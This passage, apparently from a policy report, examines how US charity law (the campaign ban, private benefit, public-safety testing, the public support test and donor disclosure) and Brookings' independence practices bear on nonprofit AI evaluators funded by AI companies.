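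The ban applies to organisations, not to the private opinions of the people who run them. Suppose the head of a hospital endorses a candidate and agrees to be named, with their job title, in a newspaper ad listing healthcare leaders who have endorsed the candidate. The campaign pays for the ad, which says the titles are only for identification. The IRS does not hold the hospital responsible. But if a university president writes in the alumni newsletter that a candidate should be re-elected, the IRS holds the university responsible because the newsletter is its official publication. This is so even if the president calls the view a personal opinion and pays for the column's share of the costs.

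This distinction is fairly easy to apply. But someone who reads the newspaper ad may well conclude that the hospital favours the candidate, and the ban does not address that impression.

The IRS checks voter guides for bias in the questions a charity sends to candidates and in the guide's content and structure. In one IRS example, a charity lawfully posts an unbiased guide on its website and links to each candidate's campaign site in the same neutral wording. But an environmental charity breaks the ban if it telephones voters before an election, asks for their views, and offers a lift to the polls only to those who seem to agree with one of the candidates, even if the callers never ask anyone to vote for her.

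Charities may also do business with candidates if they treat all candidates equally. A museum that rents its hall to the public at standard rates may rent it to a campaign for a fundraising dinner. But a theatre breaks the ban if it rents its mailing list to a candidate who supports arts funding and refuses to rent it to the others, even if the first candidate pays a market price.

### Judging how a charity argues

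A separate IRS test deals with the quality of a charity's arguments. Many research and advocacy groups are tax-exempt because they count as educational. Under the regulations, an organisation may promote a viewpoint and still count as educational, but its account of the relevant facts must be "full and fair" enough for people to form their own opinions. An organisation that mainly offers unsupported opinion does not qualify.

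Officials could abuse a standard like this by finding the facts "full and fair" whenever they liked the conclusion. In 1980 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the regulation was unconstitutionally vague, in a case brought by the feminist newspaper *Big Mama Rag*. Three years later the same court agreed with the IRS that the National Alliance, a white supremacist group, was not educational. The court said the IRS's "methodology test" had made the regulation less vague, but it did not decide whether the regulation was constitutional.

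The test appears in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 86-43* (1986). The IRS passes no judgement on the viewpoint and looks at how the organisation developed and presented it. Any of four features suggests that the method is not educational:

- Viewpoints unsupported by facts make up a significant portion of the organisation's communications.
- The organisation distorts the facts that it offers as support.
- It makes substantial use of inflammatory and disparaging terms, and bases its conclusions more on strong feeling than on objective evaluation.
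- It does not try to help its audience understand, because it ignores their background or training in the subject.

Having one of these features does not always mean failing the test, because the IRS allows for exceptional circumstances. Two charities could publish opposite conclusions about nuclear power and both pass if each sets out real evidence and reasons from it.

In a law review article, Reed (2017) argues that the published test is still too vague. Reed also objects to a fifth factor, whether the organisation presents opposing viewpoints, arguing that it makes advocacy groups accommodate speech they exist to oppose. The complaint about vagueness has some force, because an official who dislikes a conclusion may be quicker to see distortion in the argument for it, even while trying to judge only the method.

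The test is also easy to pass. An organisation can pass it with research that most experts think is wrong, and none of the four features concerns who paid for the work. Charity law addresses funding separately, through its limits on private benefit and the public support test.

### Sanctions and enforcement

The IRS reminds charities that breaking the ban may lead to an excise tax or, in extreme cases, the loss of their exemption. If a charity loses its exemption, its income becomes taxable and its donors can no longer deduct their gifts. For an organisation that relies on large donations, the loss of deductibility may well hurt more than the tax on its income.

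The best-known revocation followed the 1992 presidential election. Shortly before the vote, the Church at Pierce Creek in New York State ran newspaper advertisements urging Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton. The IRS revoked the church's exemption, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the decision in *Branch Ministries v. Rossotti* (2000), citing *Regan*. But the church argued from freedom of religion and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, did not bring a claim under the Free Speech Clause, so the ruling supports the ban less strongly than it first appears to.

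Few cases go that far. From about 2004 to 2008 the IRS ran the Political Activities Compliance Initiative, under which it investigated 47 churches in 2004 and 44 in 2006. In a letter about its work since 2004, the IRS (2008) wrote that fewer than half of the allegations it received had led to an examination. It found campaigning in more than two-thirds of the organisations it examined. In most of these cases it only told the organisation about the violation and warned against repeating it. It proposed revocation "only in a few egregious cases".

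The two-thirds figure suggests that many complaints were sound and that the usual result was a warning. It does not mean that most charities campaign for candidates, because the IRS was examining organisations that someone had already complained about.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the IRS investigated 205 charities for alleged campaigning in fiscal years 2010 to 2017. That is about 26 a year, out of more than a million charities in the country.

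Some churches have tried to provoke a court case that would test the ban. Since 2008 an advocacy group has organised Pulpit Freedom Sunday, when it encourages pastors to preach about the moral qualifications of candidates. More than thirty churches took part in the first year. The IRS investigated one of them and soon dropped the case.

Other pastors have kept taking sides in elections. Steve Smothermon, who leads Legacy Church and its nine locations in New Mexico, endorsed Republican candidates for Congress and governor in 2026 and said that laws curtailing political speech were "null and void". According to Christianity Daily's *Megachurch Pastor's Political Endorsements Renew Debate Over Johnson Amendment* (2026), his church had already distributed sample ballots highlighting its favoured candidates in 2014.

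Churches may not be a good guide to how the IRS would treat a research institute, because they receive their exemption automatically, do not file annual returns and have extra protection during audits. A Treasury watchdog calculated that in the 2019 fiscal year the IRS audited churches at a lower rate than exempt organisations as a whole. But the IRS audited exempt organisations less often than businesses and individuals, so a secular charity would not face close scrutiny either.

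### National Religious Broadcasters v. Bessent

The most important current case about the ban began in Texas in August 2024, when four Christian organisations sued the IRS. They were the membership association National Religious Broadcasters, the ministry Intercessors for America, and two churches, Sand Springs Church and First Baptist Church Waskom. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, listed under its original name, *National Religious Broadcasters v. Werfel*, they argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech and religion, and that the IRS enforced it against right-leaning churches but not left-leaning ones.

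The plaintiffs say in National Religious Broadcasters' *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) that they have kept silent rather than risk the penalties for breaking the ban. The association wants to publish its views on a few issues beside each candidate's record and urge its members to vote accordingly. The two pastors want to preach similar comparisons near election day.

The government first defended the ban, relying on *Regan* when it asked the court to dismiss the case in December 2024. In July 2025, after the change of administration, it joined the plaintiffs in proposing a settlement. Under the settlement's reading of the law, a house of worship does not intervene in a campaign when it speaks in good faith to its own congregation about "electoral politics viewed through the lens of religious faith", provided the speech is connected with religious services and goes through the house of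 worship's customary channels.

The proposed court order would have protected only the two plaintiff churches from enforcement of the ban, and only for speech of this kind. It did not cover the other two plaintiffs, which are not churches. Early coverage, such as Michigan Public's *IRS says churches can now endorse political candidates* (2025), made the proposal sound like a general permission. The government had adopted a reading of the law that would apply equally to any house of worship, but a national rule would have to come from the IRS itself, as a commentator cited by the Congressional Research Service pointed out.

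Americans United for Separation of Church and State, a secular nonprofit, objected that churches could share their political views while organisations like itself remained under the ban. It also accused the plaintiffs of using a settlement to bypass Congress, which had considered many bills to relax the ban and passed none.

On 31 March 2026 Judge J. Campbell Barker dismissed the case because the court had no power to approve the settlement. The Tax Anti-Injunction Act bars suits to restrain the assessment or collection of a tax, and the Declaratory Judgment Act has a similar exception for federal taxes. The plaintiffs argued that their case was about speech, not tax. Barker called this a "false dichotomy", since the penalty they feared was the loss of a tax benefit. If the IRS revoked their exemption, the plaintiffs could then challenge the decision in court. Barker did not decide whether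 the ban is constitutional.

Soon afterwards, the Treasury Department's *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations* promised clear standards for houses of worship but offered nothing to secular charities. It also repeated the government's view that a church's internal communications on matters of faith do not break the ban.

The plaintiffs appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. On 21 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief asking the court to reverse the dismissal. The department argues that enforcing the ban against such speech "would run headlong into the church autonomy doctrine", under which civil courts do not decide questions internal to a church (quoted in Brumley, 2026, *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court*). It also argues that the case falls within an exception to the Anti-Injunction Act.

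The Fifth Circuit is considering whether Barker was right to dismiss the case, not whether the ban is constitutional, as da Silva (2026) explains in *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case*, an article on the National Religious Broadcasters' own website. The association overstates the government's position when it tells the court that the government has recognised the ban's "constitutional invalidity". The government told the district court that the ban, properly interpreted, does not cover this kind of church speech, and that reading it more broadly would create tension with the First Amendment.

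The Fifth Circuit had not ruled by 1 October, when Brumley's article appeared, and Christianity Daily's report of 3 November mentions no decision. If the plaintiffs win this appeal and the settlement takes effect, secular charities, including any that evaluate AI companies, will still have to obey the ban. But the plaintiffs' original complaint also asked the court to declare the whole ban unconstitutional, so a later ruling on that claim could affect secular charities too.

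### Why the ban works, and what weakens it

The ban seems to affect behaviour even though the IRS has seldom enforced it, whether under Obama, Trump or Biden. The plaintiffs in Texas say they keep silent because of it. Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, expected Barker's ruling to sustain the ban's "chilling effect" on pastors, according to TaxProf Blog's *Judge Blocks IRS Deal Allowing Churches to Endorse Political Candidates* (2026).

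The size of the possible penalty probably explains much of this. A charity gains little from endorsing a candidate, and it could lose its tax exemption and, with it, many of its donors. The central offence is also easy to recognise. A board chair can tell without a lawyer that they shouldn't ask people at a charity's meeting to vote for someone.

Endorsements are also public, since they are meant to reach voters, so the IRS can look for violations without inside information. During its compliance programme it searched the internet every quarter for further violations. It also compared state records of campaign donations with its own list of exempt organisations and found 269 possible donations by charities, according to the Center for Effective Government. The IRS investigated 92 of them and sent written advisories in 65 cases. In another 21 it found no violation, apparently because the state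 databases contained errors.

The ban is much less clear for statements that stop short of an endorsement. The IRS doesn't say how much weight it gives each factor when it judges issue advertisements, and it warns that a combination of activities may change the result. A cautious charity may therefore avoid saying something the law allows, while a bolder one may make statements that come close to breaking the ban and defend them afterwards.

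Politics can also influence enforcement, because the IRS is part of an administration whose party runs candidates. The Texas plaintiffs accuse the agency of favouring the left. The National Taxpayers Union's *Judge Stops IRS Deal That Would Allow Nonprofit Political Speech* says the ban allowed the agency to abuse its authority during the Tea Party scandal. That scandal was mainly about how the IRS handled conservative groups' applications for tax exemption, so it is weak evidence about the campaign ban, but it helps explain why many conservatives distrust the agency's judgement of political speech.

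The government's own change of position is better evidence. It defended the ban in December 2024, but by July 2025 it had agreed not to enforce it against certain speech by two churches, even though Congress had not amended the ban. Barker, whom Trump appointed, refused to approve that agreement, so courts can resist an administration's wishes. But they cannot make the IRS open investigations it does not want to open. In October 2026, *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* (Hamill, 2026) reported that the agency was not litigating cases under the ban. For now, a church that endorses a candidate has little to fear from the IRS, though a later administration could change that.

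## What charity law says about donors and paid testing

The campaign ban limits what a charity may say and do about candidates, but not who may pay for its work. An evaluator could take its whole budget from one AI company and still comply with the ban, as long as it stayed out of elections. On its *Governance* page, Transluce calls itself an "Independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit" and sensibly links to a separate independence policy beside those words, since the tax status alone would establish only that it is a nonprofit.

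Other tax rules for charities are more relevant to whether evaluators paid by AI companies can be independent. They cover who benefits from a charity's work, when paid testing counts as charitable, how heavily a charity relies on a few donors, and what it must report about those donors.

### Private benefit

A 501(c)(3) organisation must serve public rather than private interests. The law bans what tax lawyers call inurement, which is when insiders such as founders and directors take the organisation's earnings for themselves. The rule against private benefit is broader and also covers advantages to outsiders. The Tax Court defined private benefit as "nonincidental benefits conferred on disinterested persons that serve private interests".

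The definition comes from *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner*, a 1989 U.S. Tax Court case about a Virginia school that trained campaign managers and other political professionals. The general counsel of the National Republican Congressional Committee, an association of Republican members of the House, incorporated the school in 1986. The school called itself an "outgrowth" of the committee's own training course. The committee gave it furniture and computers, and the committee's executive director sat on the school's first board.

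However, the school kept some distance from the party. It developed its own courses, did not train candidates and took no part in campaigns. Applicants did not have to declare a party, although the school could often guess from their references and past jobs. The case depended on who benefited from the school's teaching, so nobody needed to show that it had broken the campaign ban. The IRS argued that the school substantially benefited Republican candidates and party organisations. LexPlug's case summary, *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner*, says that an educational organisation that primarily benefits a single political party has a substantial non-exempt purpose and cannot be a 501(c)(3) organisation.

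The IRS refused the school's application for exemption, and the Tax Court agreed. The school argued that the rule covered only benefits to insiders, but the court held that a charity can also serve a private interest by benefiting people who have no control over it. The IRS still used similar reasoning when it revoked a partisan training programme's exemption in *Determination Letter 1128034* (2011). That exemption was under section 501(c)(4), the part of the tax code for social welfare organisations.

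*Private Benefit Under IRC 501(c)(3)*, an IRS training text by Megosh, Scollick and colleagues, compares the Academy with a school for bank employees that did qualify. Both gave formal training in a trade, but the bank school was open to the staff of every bank in the area. Megosh and colleagues think that the Academy would probably have qualified if it had been truly non-partisan, and that the bank school would have failed if it had trained only one bank's staff.

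An evaluator that tests models for one AI company looks like a school for one bank. It would have a stronger case if it offered the same tests to every AI company on the same terms, and stronger still if it published what it learned. This kind of neutrality between businesses is closer to what an evaluator needs than neutrality between political candidates.

Charities may still benefit businesses incidentally, which means the benefit must be a by-product of the public good they do and small by comparison. In one of the training text's examples, a charity treated the water of a large public lake. Lakefront owners helped pay for the work and gained from it, but the charity could not have cleaned the lake for the public without benefiting them. In another, the residents of a city block formed an organisation to plant trees and pick up litter there. The IRS refused it an exemption because it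 mainly improved its members' property.

Private benefit is compared with the public benefit of the particular activity, not of everything the charity does. An evaluator therefore could not justify a private service to one company by pointing to its other useful research. Testing a model and publishing the results would be fairly easy to defend, even though the company learns about faults and can tell customers that an outsider checked its work. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, where it debugs training runs mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, would be much harder for a charity to defend.

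When a business has significant control over a charity's activities, courts have also treated that as a sign of a private purpose. A contract that lets an AI company veto a review might count as this kind of control, although one clause would probably not decide the matter.

The IRS can refuse an organisation an exemption for helping a business even if the business doesn't pay for the help. Another organisation in the training text promoted a commercial radio station's classical music programmes, found sponsors for the station and sold subscriptions to its programme guide. The station had no representatives on the organisation's board, and the founders seem only to have wanted to keep classical music on the air. The IRS still refused the exemption, because the station would otherwise have had to buy these services.

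So an evaluator could have a private benefit problem even if it refused all money from AI companies, and a charity funded partly by people who gain from its work may have none. The rule also does little to prevent bias. If an evaluator mostly served the public but softened a paragraph to please a donor, the IRS would be unlikely to notice, and the donor's advantage might well be too small to matter. Megosh and colleagues admit that the private benefit rule is hard to apply even in ordinary cases because so much depends on the facts.

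### Testing for public safety

One exempt purpose in section 501(c)(3), "testing for public safety", sounds like it would cover AI evaluators. Congress added it in 1954, the year of the Johnson Amendment. The Senate report on the bill described organisations that test consumer products, such as electrical products, to see whether they are acceptable for use by the general public. Two IRS rulings from the 1960s, one on boats and one on drugs, show how far the purpose extends.

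The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-61* (1965) describes an organisation that tested equipment for pleasure boats, including stoves, fuel tanks and navigation lights. Its bylaws required its members, mainly an association of engine and boat manufacturers and a group of marine insurers, to fund its budget. Manufacturers also paid for tests, at cost. Submitting products was voluntary and open to any manufacturer. The organisation put its label on products that met its minimum requirements and regularly published its standards. A committee made up largely of licensed engineers supervised the technical work. The head of the US Coast Guard, or a representative, was a member but paid no dues.

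The IRS held that the organisation was tax-exempt even though the industry whose products it judged paid most of its costs.

Three years later, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968) dealt with a nonprofit that tested drugs on patients for pharmaceutical companies. The companies chose the drugs, provided all of the nonprofit's income and used the results to seek approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Scientific and medical journals could publish the results.

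The IRS refused the exemption. It reasoned that the work was not scientific research under the tax rules, however skilled the people doing it were, because drug companies ordinarily carry out clinical testing as part of their business. It also said the testing was "merely a service performed for the manufacturer" and not testing for public safety, because a drug is not a consumer product until the FDA approves it.

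Industry paid for the testing in both cases, so the source of the money cannot explain why the IRS reached opposite results. The boat organisation set standards, offered its tests to a whole industry and labelled products to guide buyers. The drug testers helped particular companies meet a legal requirement, and the IRS ruled against them even though they published their results.

Neither ruling concerns software, and it is hard to say which one paid AI evaluation resembles more. A chatbot that millions of people use is at least somewhat like a consumer product. An evaluator that tested any company's chatbot against published standards, charged only its costs and announced which chatbots passed would be much like the boat organisation. Testing before release need not undermine the comparison, since the boat organisation also accepted products not yet on sale.

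Much of evaluators' work fits less well. They study unreleased models, AI agents that only a company's staff use, and the company's own monitoring systems, none of which is obviously a consumer product. If a law required AI companies to pay for outside tests before releasing a model, those tests would also look more like the drug trials, which could weaken a charity's claim that paid evaluation is charitable.

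Control over the results also matters. Under a 1976 ruling, the IRS can treat business-funded research as charitable if the researchers publish the results promptly. An organisation that ran drug trials for people with multiple sclerosis relied on that ruling when it applied for tax exemption. The IRS turned it down in *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017), citing the 1968 drug ruling. One sponsor's contracts made the trial data its "sole and exclusive property" and required the researchers to submit any planned publication 60 days in advance. The researchers could not publish results from a trial at several centres until every centre's results were in or all the centres had abandoned the trial.

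AI evaluators will recognise some of these terms. But the organisation's contracts mostly named and paid a for-profit clinic owned by one of its directors, which was another serious problem. The letter also has no force as precedent, so it is only a rough guide to how the IRS would treat an evaluator whose client could review and redact its reports.

An evaluator that depends on donations might not want to qualify as a safety tester anyway. As the IRS told the boat organisation, donors cannot deduct gifts to an organisation whose only exempt purpose is testing for public safety. They can deduct gifts to scientific and educational organisations. In *Rev. Rul. 68-164* (1968), the IRS held that a group that developed and distributed safety standards for small boats was educational. An evaluator that published its test methods and safety standards could argue that it is educational too.

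A charity can also do some commercial testing. Under the University of Arizona's *Clinical Trials* guidance, income from drug tests that merely satisfy the FDA's requirements is taxed as unrelated business income, while income from trials in which patients receive a drug intended for their own disease is not. An evaluator with a large programme of public research could similarly sell a few private tests and pay tax on the profit, but it would risk its tax exemption if it mostly sold private tests.

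### The public support test

Most 501(c)(3) organisations are either public charities, which draw on a broad range of supporters, or private foundations, which usually get their money from one or a few sources. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* describes the calculation the IRS uses to tell them apart. A charity normally passes if at least one-third of its support over five years comes from the general public, government bodies or other publicly supported charities.

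Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, so the charity needs a broad range of sources (Public Counsel, 2025). The cap applies to gifts from individuals, companies and private foundations, but generally not to those from governments or publicly supported charities.

Suppose that an evaluator receives $20 million over five years. An AI company gives $12 million, a private foundation gives $5 million, and many small donors together give $3 million, none of them more than $100,000. The cap is 2% of $20 million, or $0.4 million, so the AI company and the foundation each add only $0.4 million to public support. The small gifts count in full. Public support is $3.8 million, or 19% of the total, which is well below the one-third mark.

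Suppose the AI company instead pays the $12 million as a fee for work that carries out the evaluator's charitable purpose. Under the Treasury regulation, which Tax Notes reproduces, the evaluator leaves such fees out of both public support and total support. Total support falls to $8 million, the cap falls to $0.16 million, and the public support share rises to 39.5%.

| | Received | Public support if the $12m is a gift | Public support if the $12m is a charitable fee |
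|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | $12m | $0.4m | Left out |
| Private foundation | $5m | $0.4m | $0.16m |
| Small donors | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Public support | | $3.8m | $3.16m |
| Total support | | $20m | $8m |
| Share | | 19% | 39.5% |

The evaluator gets the same money from the same company either way, but it passes only if the money is a fee rather than a gift. This is backwards as a measure of independence, because a company can stop buying tests at least as easily as it can stop making gifts.

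Under the regulation, a charity that gets almost all its money from fees cannot pass the test. The regulation's example is an organisation that receives $500,000 under a research contract with the Department of Transportation and only $5,000 in small contributions, mostly from employees and business associates. The evaluator in the worked example gets 60% of its money from fees but also receives $3 million from small donors, so this rule would probably not apply to it. A charity can also qualify as a public charity through a second test, which does count fees towards total support. But only the first $5,000 a year from each payer, or 1% of the charity's support if that is more, counts as public support. The evaluator would fail the second test, but it needs to pass only one of the two.

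The fee must also be for charitable work, the same problem the drug testers faced. If the IRS treated the tests as a commercial service, the evaluator would have to include its profit from them in total support. A $1 million profit would bring the total to $9 million and the public share to about 35%, still just enough to pass. But commercial testing would then provide most of the evaluator's income, which would put its exemption at risk.

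Even with a gift, the evaluator has other ways to pass. A charity with at least 10% public support can qualify on its facts and circumstances if it keeps trying to attract new public or government money. The IRS then considers, among other things, how many sources of support the charity has, whether it regularly publishes widely used studies, and whether its board represents the public rather than a few donors. People with expertise in the field count towards a representative board. With 19% public support, the evaluator could try this route, and an independent board and a good publication record would help. The board factor is the closest the test comes to assessing who controls the charity, although a charity doesn't generally need to satisfy every factor.

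A charity may also leave out an unusual grant when calculating its share of public support. This is a large, unexpected contribution, generally from a disinterested party, that would otherwise lower the share. If the IRS accepted the AI company's $12 million as an unusual grant, the share would again be 39.5%. The charity would find this hard to argue if the company gave money every year or if the charity was judging the company's models. For a charity's first five years, the IRS asks only whether it can reasonably expect to pass the public support test, which helps in a field as young as AI evaluation.

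A charity that fails both the one-third test and the facts-and-circumstances test for two years running becomes a private foundation but keeps its tax exemption. It must file a different annual return, pay tax on its net investment income and follow stricter rules about dealings with its large donors. The change would be a nuisance for an evaluator and might put off some donors, but the same AI company could keep funding its work as long as the evaluator followed those rules. None of this applies to an organisation that operates exclusively to test for public safety, because section 509(a)(4) of the tax code excludes it from private foundation status whoever funds it.

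The test measures how many donors a charity has, not whether they share an interest. If the $12 million came from thirty employees of the AI company, each giving $400,000, every dollar would count as public support, and the evaluator's share would be 77%. The regulation treats a donor and certain related persons, such as close relatives, as one donor, but working for the same company does not make people related.

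The same thing can happen if the money passes through another charity. If the AI company gave $12 million to a publicly supported charity that then chose to fund the evaluator, the whole sum would count as public support and the share would again be 77%. The cap would apply only if the company had expressly or implicitly earmarked the money for the evaluator. The earmarking rule partly answers Bak-Coleman's doubts about intermediaries, because it covers the case where a charity may merely be passing money along, but it would not cover a charity that simply knew what its main donor liked.

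Free model use might not count in the public support calculation, because the regulation excludes donated services that the donor cannot deduct. If the IRS regards free tokens as a service, which seems likely, an evaluator could accept any amount of them without changing its public support.

### What the public sees of donors

Charities file an annual return, usually Form 990, which anyone can read. It lists their income, spending, directors and highest salaries. They must also give the IRS the names and addresses of their substantial contributors, generally those who gave at least $5,000 in the year, but public charities can remove the names from the public copy. Charities report fees as income from their programmes, without naming the clients who paid them.

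Private foundations have to make their donors' names public. So an evaluator that failed the public support test because it relied on one AI company would have to reveal that donor, while an evaluator that passed could keep the donor's name private. If the donor is itself a private foundation, readers can still find the grant in the foundation's own public return. An AI company files no such return, so its gifts to an evaluator that passed become public only if the company or the evaluator announces them, as METR does when it lists its main donors and describes the free tokens it receives.

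Some organisations object even to giving donors' names to the IRS. The Buckeye Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Ohio, sued the agency, arguing that the requirement violated its First Amendment rights. Organisations that bring such suits fear that donors to an unpopular cause will stop giving if their names may leak. In a brief supporting the institute, the Iowa Attorney General (2025) cited a court's finding that the IRS had acknowledged at least fourteen unauthorised disclosures of Form 990 information since 2010.

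The district court held that the government had to meet exacting scrutiny, a demanding legal standard. *The Buckeye Institute and Donor Disclosure* (Brunson, 2026) reports that the court would not decide the case without judging the witnesses. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed and upheld the donor disclosure requirement. *In Free Speech v. Dark Money Disclosure Case About Large Nonprofit Donors* (Beihl, 2026) dates the Sixth Circuit's ruling to 25 November 2026.

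Another challenge, filed in July by lawyers from the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, is under way in Washington (Cohn, 2026, *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists*). They argue that the IRS examines very few nonprofit returns and could get the information it needs in narrower ways (National Taxpayers Union, *Young America's Foundation v. Internal Revenue Service*). The point about enforcement is fair, but without donors' names the IRS would find it harder to check whether a charity meets the public support test, because it could not easily tell whether several large gifts came from the same donor.

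States that want donors' names also face more resistance. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a faith-based nonprofit, could go to federal court to challenge a state attorney general's subpoena for its donors' names. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) explains that the decision concerned the charity's right to bring the challenge. The ruling did not create a general right to keep donors secret.

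These cases are about what the government may collect. Even if the challengers in Washington lose, public charities can still keep their donors' names out of the public return, and readers will still have to rely on the AI company or the evaluator to disclose whether the company gave the evaluator money.

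## How think tanks build a nonpartisan reputation

Under the proposal's second condition, a reputational test, informed people from opposing camps must trust that the evaluator's findings are its own. The test is modelled on nonpartisan think tanks, which are research institutes that try to influence public policy without belonging to a party. Brookings, in Washington, is among the oldest and most prestigious. As a 501(c)(3) organisation it must obey the campaign ban, but so must many charities without a reputation for fairness. So Brookings has to earn trust through its own rules, its choice of people and its record.

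### Brookings's rules

Brookings takes no positions as an institution and gives its scholars final authority over their methods, analysis, conclusions and presentation, so two of them can publish opposite opinions of the same bill. A donor who wants a different conclusion has to persuade the scholar, because nobody above the scholar is supposed to change it. AI evaluators would find this hard to copy in full, because the public wants one answer on whether a new model is dangerous, not a separate verdict from each researcher.

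Under Brookings' *Donor guidelines*, staff review every source of money and its terms. Brookings has published a list of its donors since 1983. It refuses anonymity to companies, corporate foundations and governments, and discourages it for other donors. It doesn't accept money for proprietary research, which serves the funder rather than the public. Funders need permission each time they use Brookings' name or logo. Foreign governments typically provide less than 5% of its funds. The guidelines set no limit on what one company may give, although Brookings says no single source of funding is dominant.

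Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025), which dates from 2008, covers scholars' own interests and counts the appearance of a conflict as a conflict. Employees and resident scholars need written approval from a vice president and the general counsel's office before they do paid consulting related to their work, join an outside board or advise a government. They also need it for any related outside activity that pays more than $15,000. If such an activity is relevant to their work, they must disclose it on their public profiles within thirty days and ordinarily keep the notice up for a year after it ends. They may not accept gifts worth more than $150 in total from anyone they deal with at work, or speaking fees from anyone who directly funds their research.

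The policy also requires a scholar to get approval if a close relative works for an organisation that directly funds the scholar's research. Anthropic's definition of independence leaves out this kind of tie. The policy's specific rule on shareholdings would suit AI evaluators less well, because it applies only to holdings above 5% of a company. Someone could own $20 billion of shares in a $500 billion company and stay below that threshold, so the policy's general ban on conflicts would have to cover such a case.

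Brookings staff may give candidates nonpartisan policy advice, but they may not do partisan work on the institution's behalf. They can be politically active in their own time if they keep that activity separate from their Brookings role, which may require them to get approval and disclose the activity.

Brookings enforces these rules itself. It can dismiss people who break them, but its managers can also approve a conflict of interest or, in rare cases, waive public disclosure. Brookings adds that "nothing in these policies creates any legal or contractual rights or duties". A reader who suspects a breach has no equivalent of the IRS to complain to, so Brookings's main incentive to follow its rules is to avoid a scandal that would damage its reputation.

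### Who runs Brookings, and where outsiders place it

Brookings' *Board of Trustees* lists 48 trustees with legal responsibility for the institution. Most made their careers in business or finance, at firms such as Goldman Sachs, Lazard, the Carlyle Group and IBM. Only one is listed with a past elected office: Joe Straus, a Republican and former speaker of the Texas House of Representatives. Former officials from both parties are among the senior and lifetime trustees, who don't have this legal responsibility. Brookings asks its board to look after its integrity, finances and scholarly independence, but doesn't mention party balance.

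Brookings is a weaker example of mixed leadership than the proposal assumes. Its president, Cecilia Rouse, was President Biden's chief economic adviser. Strobe Talbott, who led Brookings during the first three controversies described below, had been deputy secretary of state under President Clinton.

Outsiders usually place the Brookings Institution slightly to the left. The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, called it left-leaning in *Top Brookings economist forced out over biz-backed study*. Annenberg Classroom's *Brookings Institution*, a profile for students, lists its political leaning as liberal but says it has a "well-earned reputation for scholarly excellence". Media Bias Fact Check's *Brookings Institution* (Van Zandt, 2016) rates it "Left-Center" for bias, based partly on donations to mainly Democratic candidates, and "Very High" for factual reporting. InfluenceWatch's *Brookings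 Institution*, published by a conservative research group, calls it "aligned with the political establishment".

These are editors' opinions rather than survey results, but they suggest that people can trust an organisation's facts while believing that it has a political leaning. If so, people could trust an AI evaluator whose staff have views about AI, as long as it convinced them that those views do not change its results.

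### Foreign money in 2014

Brookings's reputation has survived several embarrassments. The first came in 2014, when the New York Times reported that more than a dozen Washington research groups had taken tens of millions of dollars from foreign governments while promoting policies that often matched the donors' priorities (Lipton, Williams and Confessore, *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks*).

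Qatar was Brookings's largest foreign donor. In 2013 it agreed to give $14.8 million over four years, partly for a Brookings centre in Doha. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at the centre, said he had learned at his job interview that his papers could not criticise the Qatari government. He called such criticism a "no-go zone" and said members of Congress who relied on Brookings reports were "not getting the full story".

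Brookings executives cited policies the institution already had that were meant to keep funders' views out of its research. They also pointed to Doha reports that questioned Qatar's education reforms and criticised its role in supporting militants in Syria. Those reports are good evidence that the centre did not ban all criticism, but they don't rule out a narrower unwritten limit, because they can't show whether scholars avoided certain subjects. Another Brookings scholar told the reporters that a donor with apparent ties to the Turkish government had suspended its support after a colleague criticised Turkey. The scholar said, "It is the self-censorship that really affects us over time."

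Much of the evidence came from outside Brookings. The reporters obtained emails through Norway's open-records law, including one in which a Brookings scholar offered to help a Norwegian official get a meeting at the State Department. The Qatari foreign ministry had announced on its website that the Doha centre would reflect "the bright image of Qatar" in the media.

Brookings replied that the article contained "major omissions, distortions, and errors", according to KQED's *U.S. Think Tanks Influenced by Foreign Governments?* (2014). Its president at the time defended foreign governments' donations as having "no strings attached" (The New Republic, *Brookings President*). Brookings says that it chose not to renew Qatar's funding in early 2017, more than two years after the article, and then closed the Doha centre. But the Associated Press reports that Brookings's president decided in 2019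 to stop taking new Qatari donations (Suderman and Mustian, 2022, *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar*).

### Robert Litan's resignation in 2015

Robert Litan was an economist and an unpaid, nonresident fellow at Brookings. In July 2015 he and Hal Singer published *Good Intentions Gone Wrong* (Litan and Singer, 2015), a study criticising a proposed Labor Department rule that would have required retirement advisers to act in their customers' best interest. They disclosed in a footnote that the Capital Group, an investment manager, had provided funding, and the same footnote gave Litan's Brookings title.

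Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supported the proposed rule, asked Litan for details after he testified about the study. *Senator Warren Sends Letters to Brookings, Labor Dept* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2015) reports that he told her the Capital Group had funded the whole study, paying his consulting firm $85,000, of which he received $38,800. The company had also given "feedback on our initial outline and some editorial comments", which the footnote did not mention. Warren wrote to Brookings on 29 September, and Litan resigned the same day.

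The rule that Brookings cited was only a few months old. In June, Brookings had asked nonresident fellows to use their main job title, not their Brookings one, for outside work, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Warren, Brookings Under Fire for Economist's Resignation*. Litan told The Hill, in *Ousted Brookings economist lashes back at Warren*, that the matter had come up after the hearing, but that the tone of his conversations with Brookings "changed completely" only after Warren's letter. He denied that the Capital Group had dictated his conclusions. The Hill's *Dem economists attack Elizabeth Warren over Brookings firing* reported that five prominent Democratic economists criticised both Warren and Brookings.

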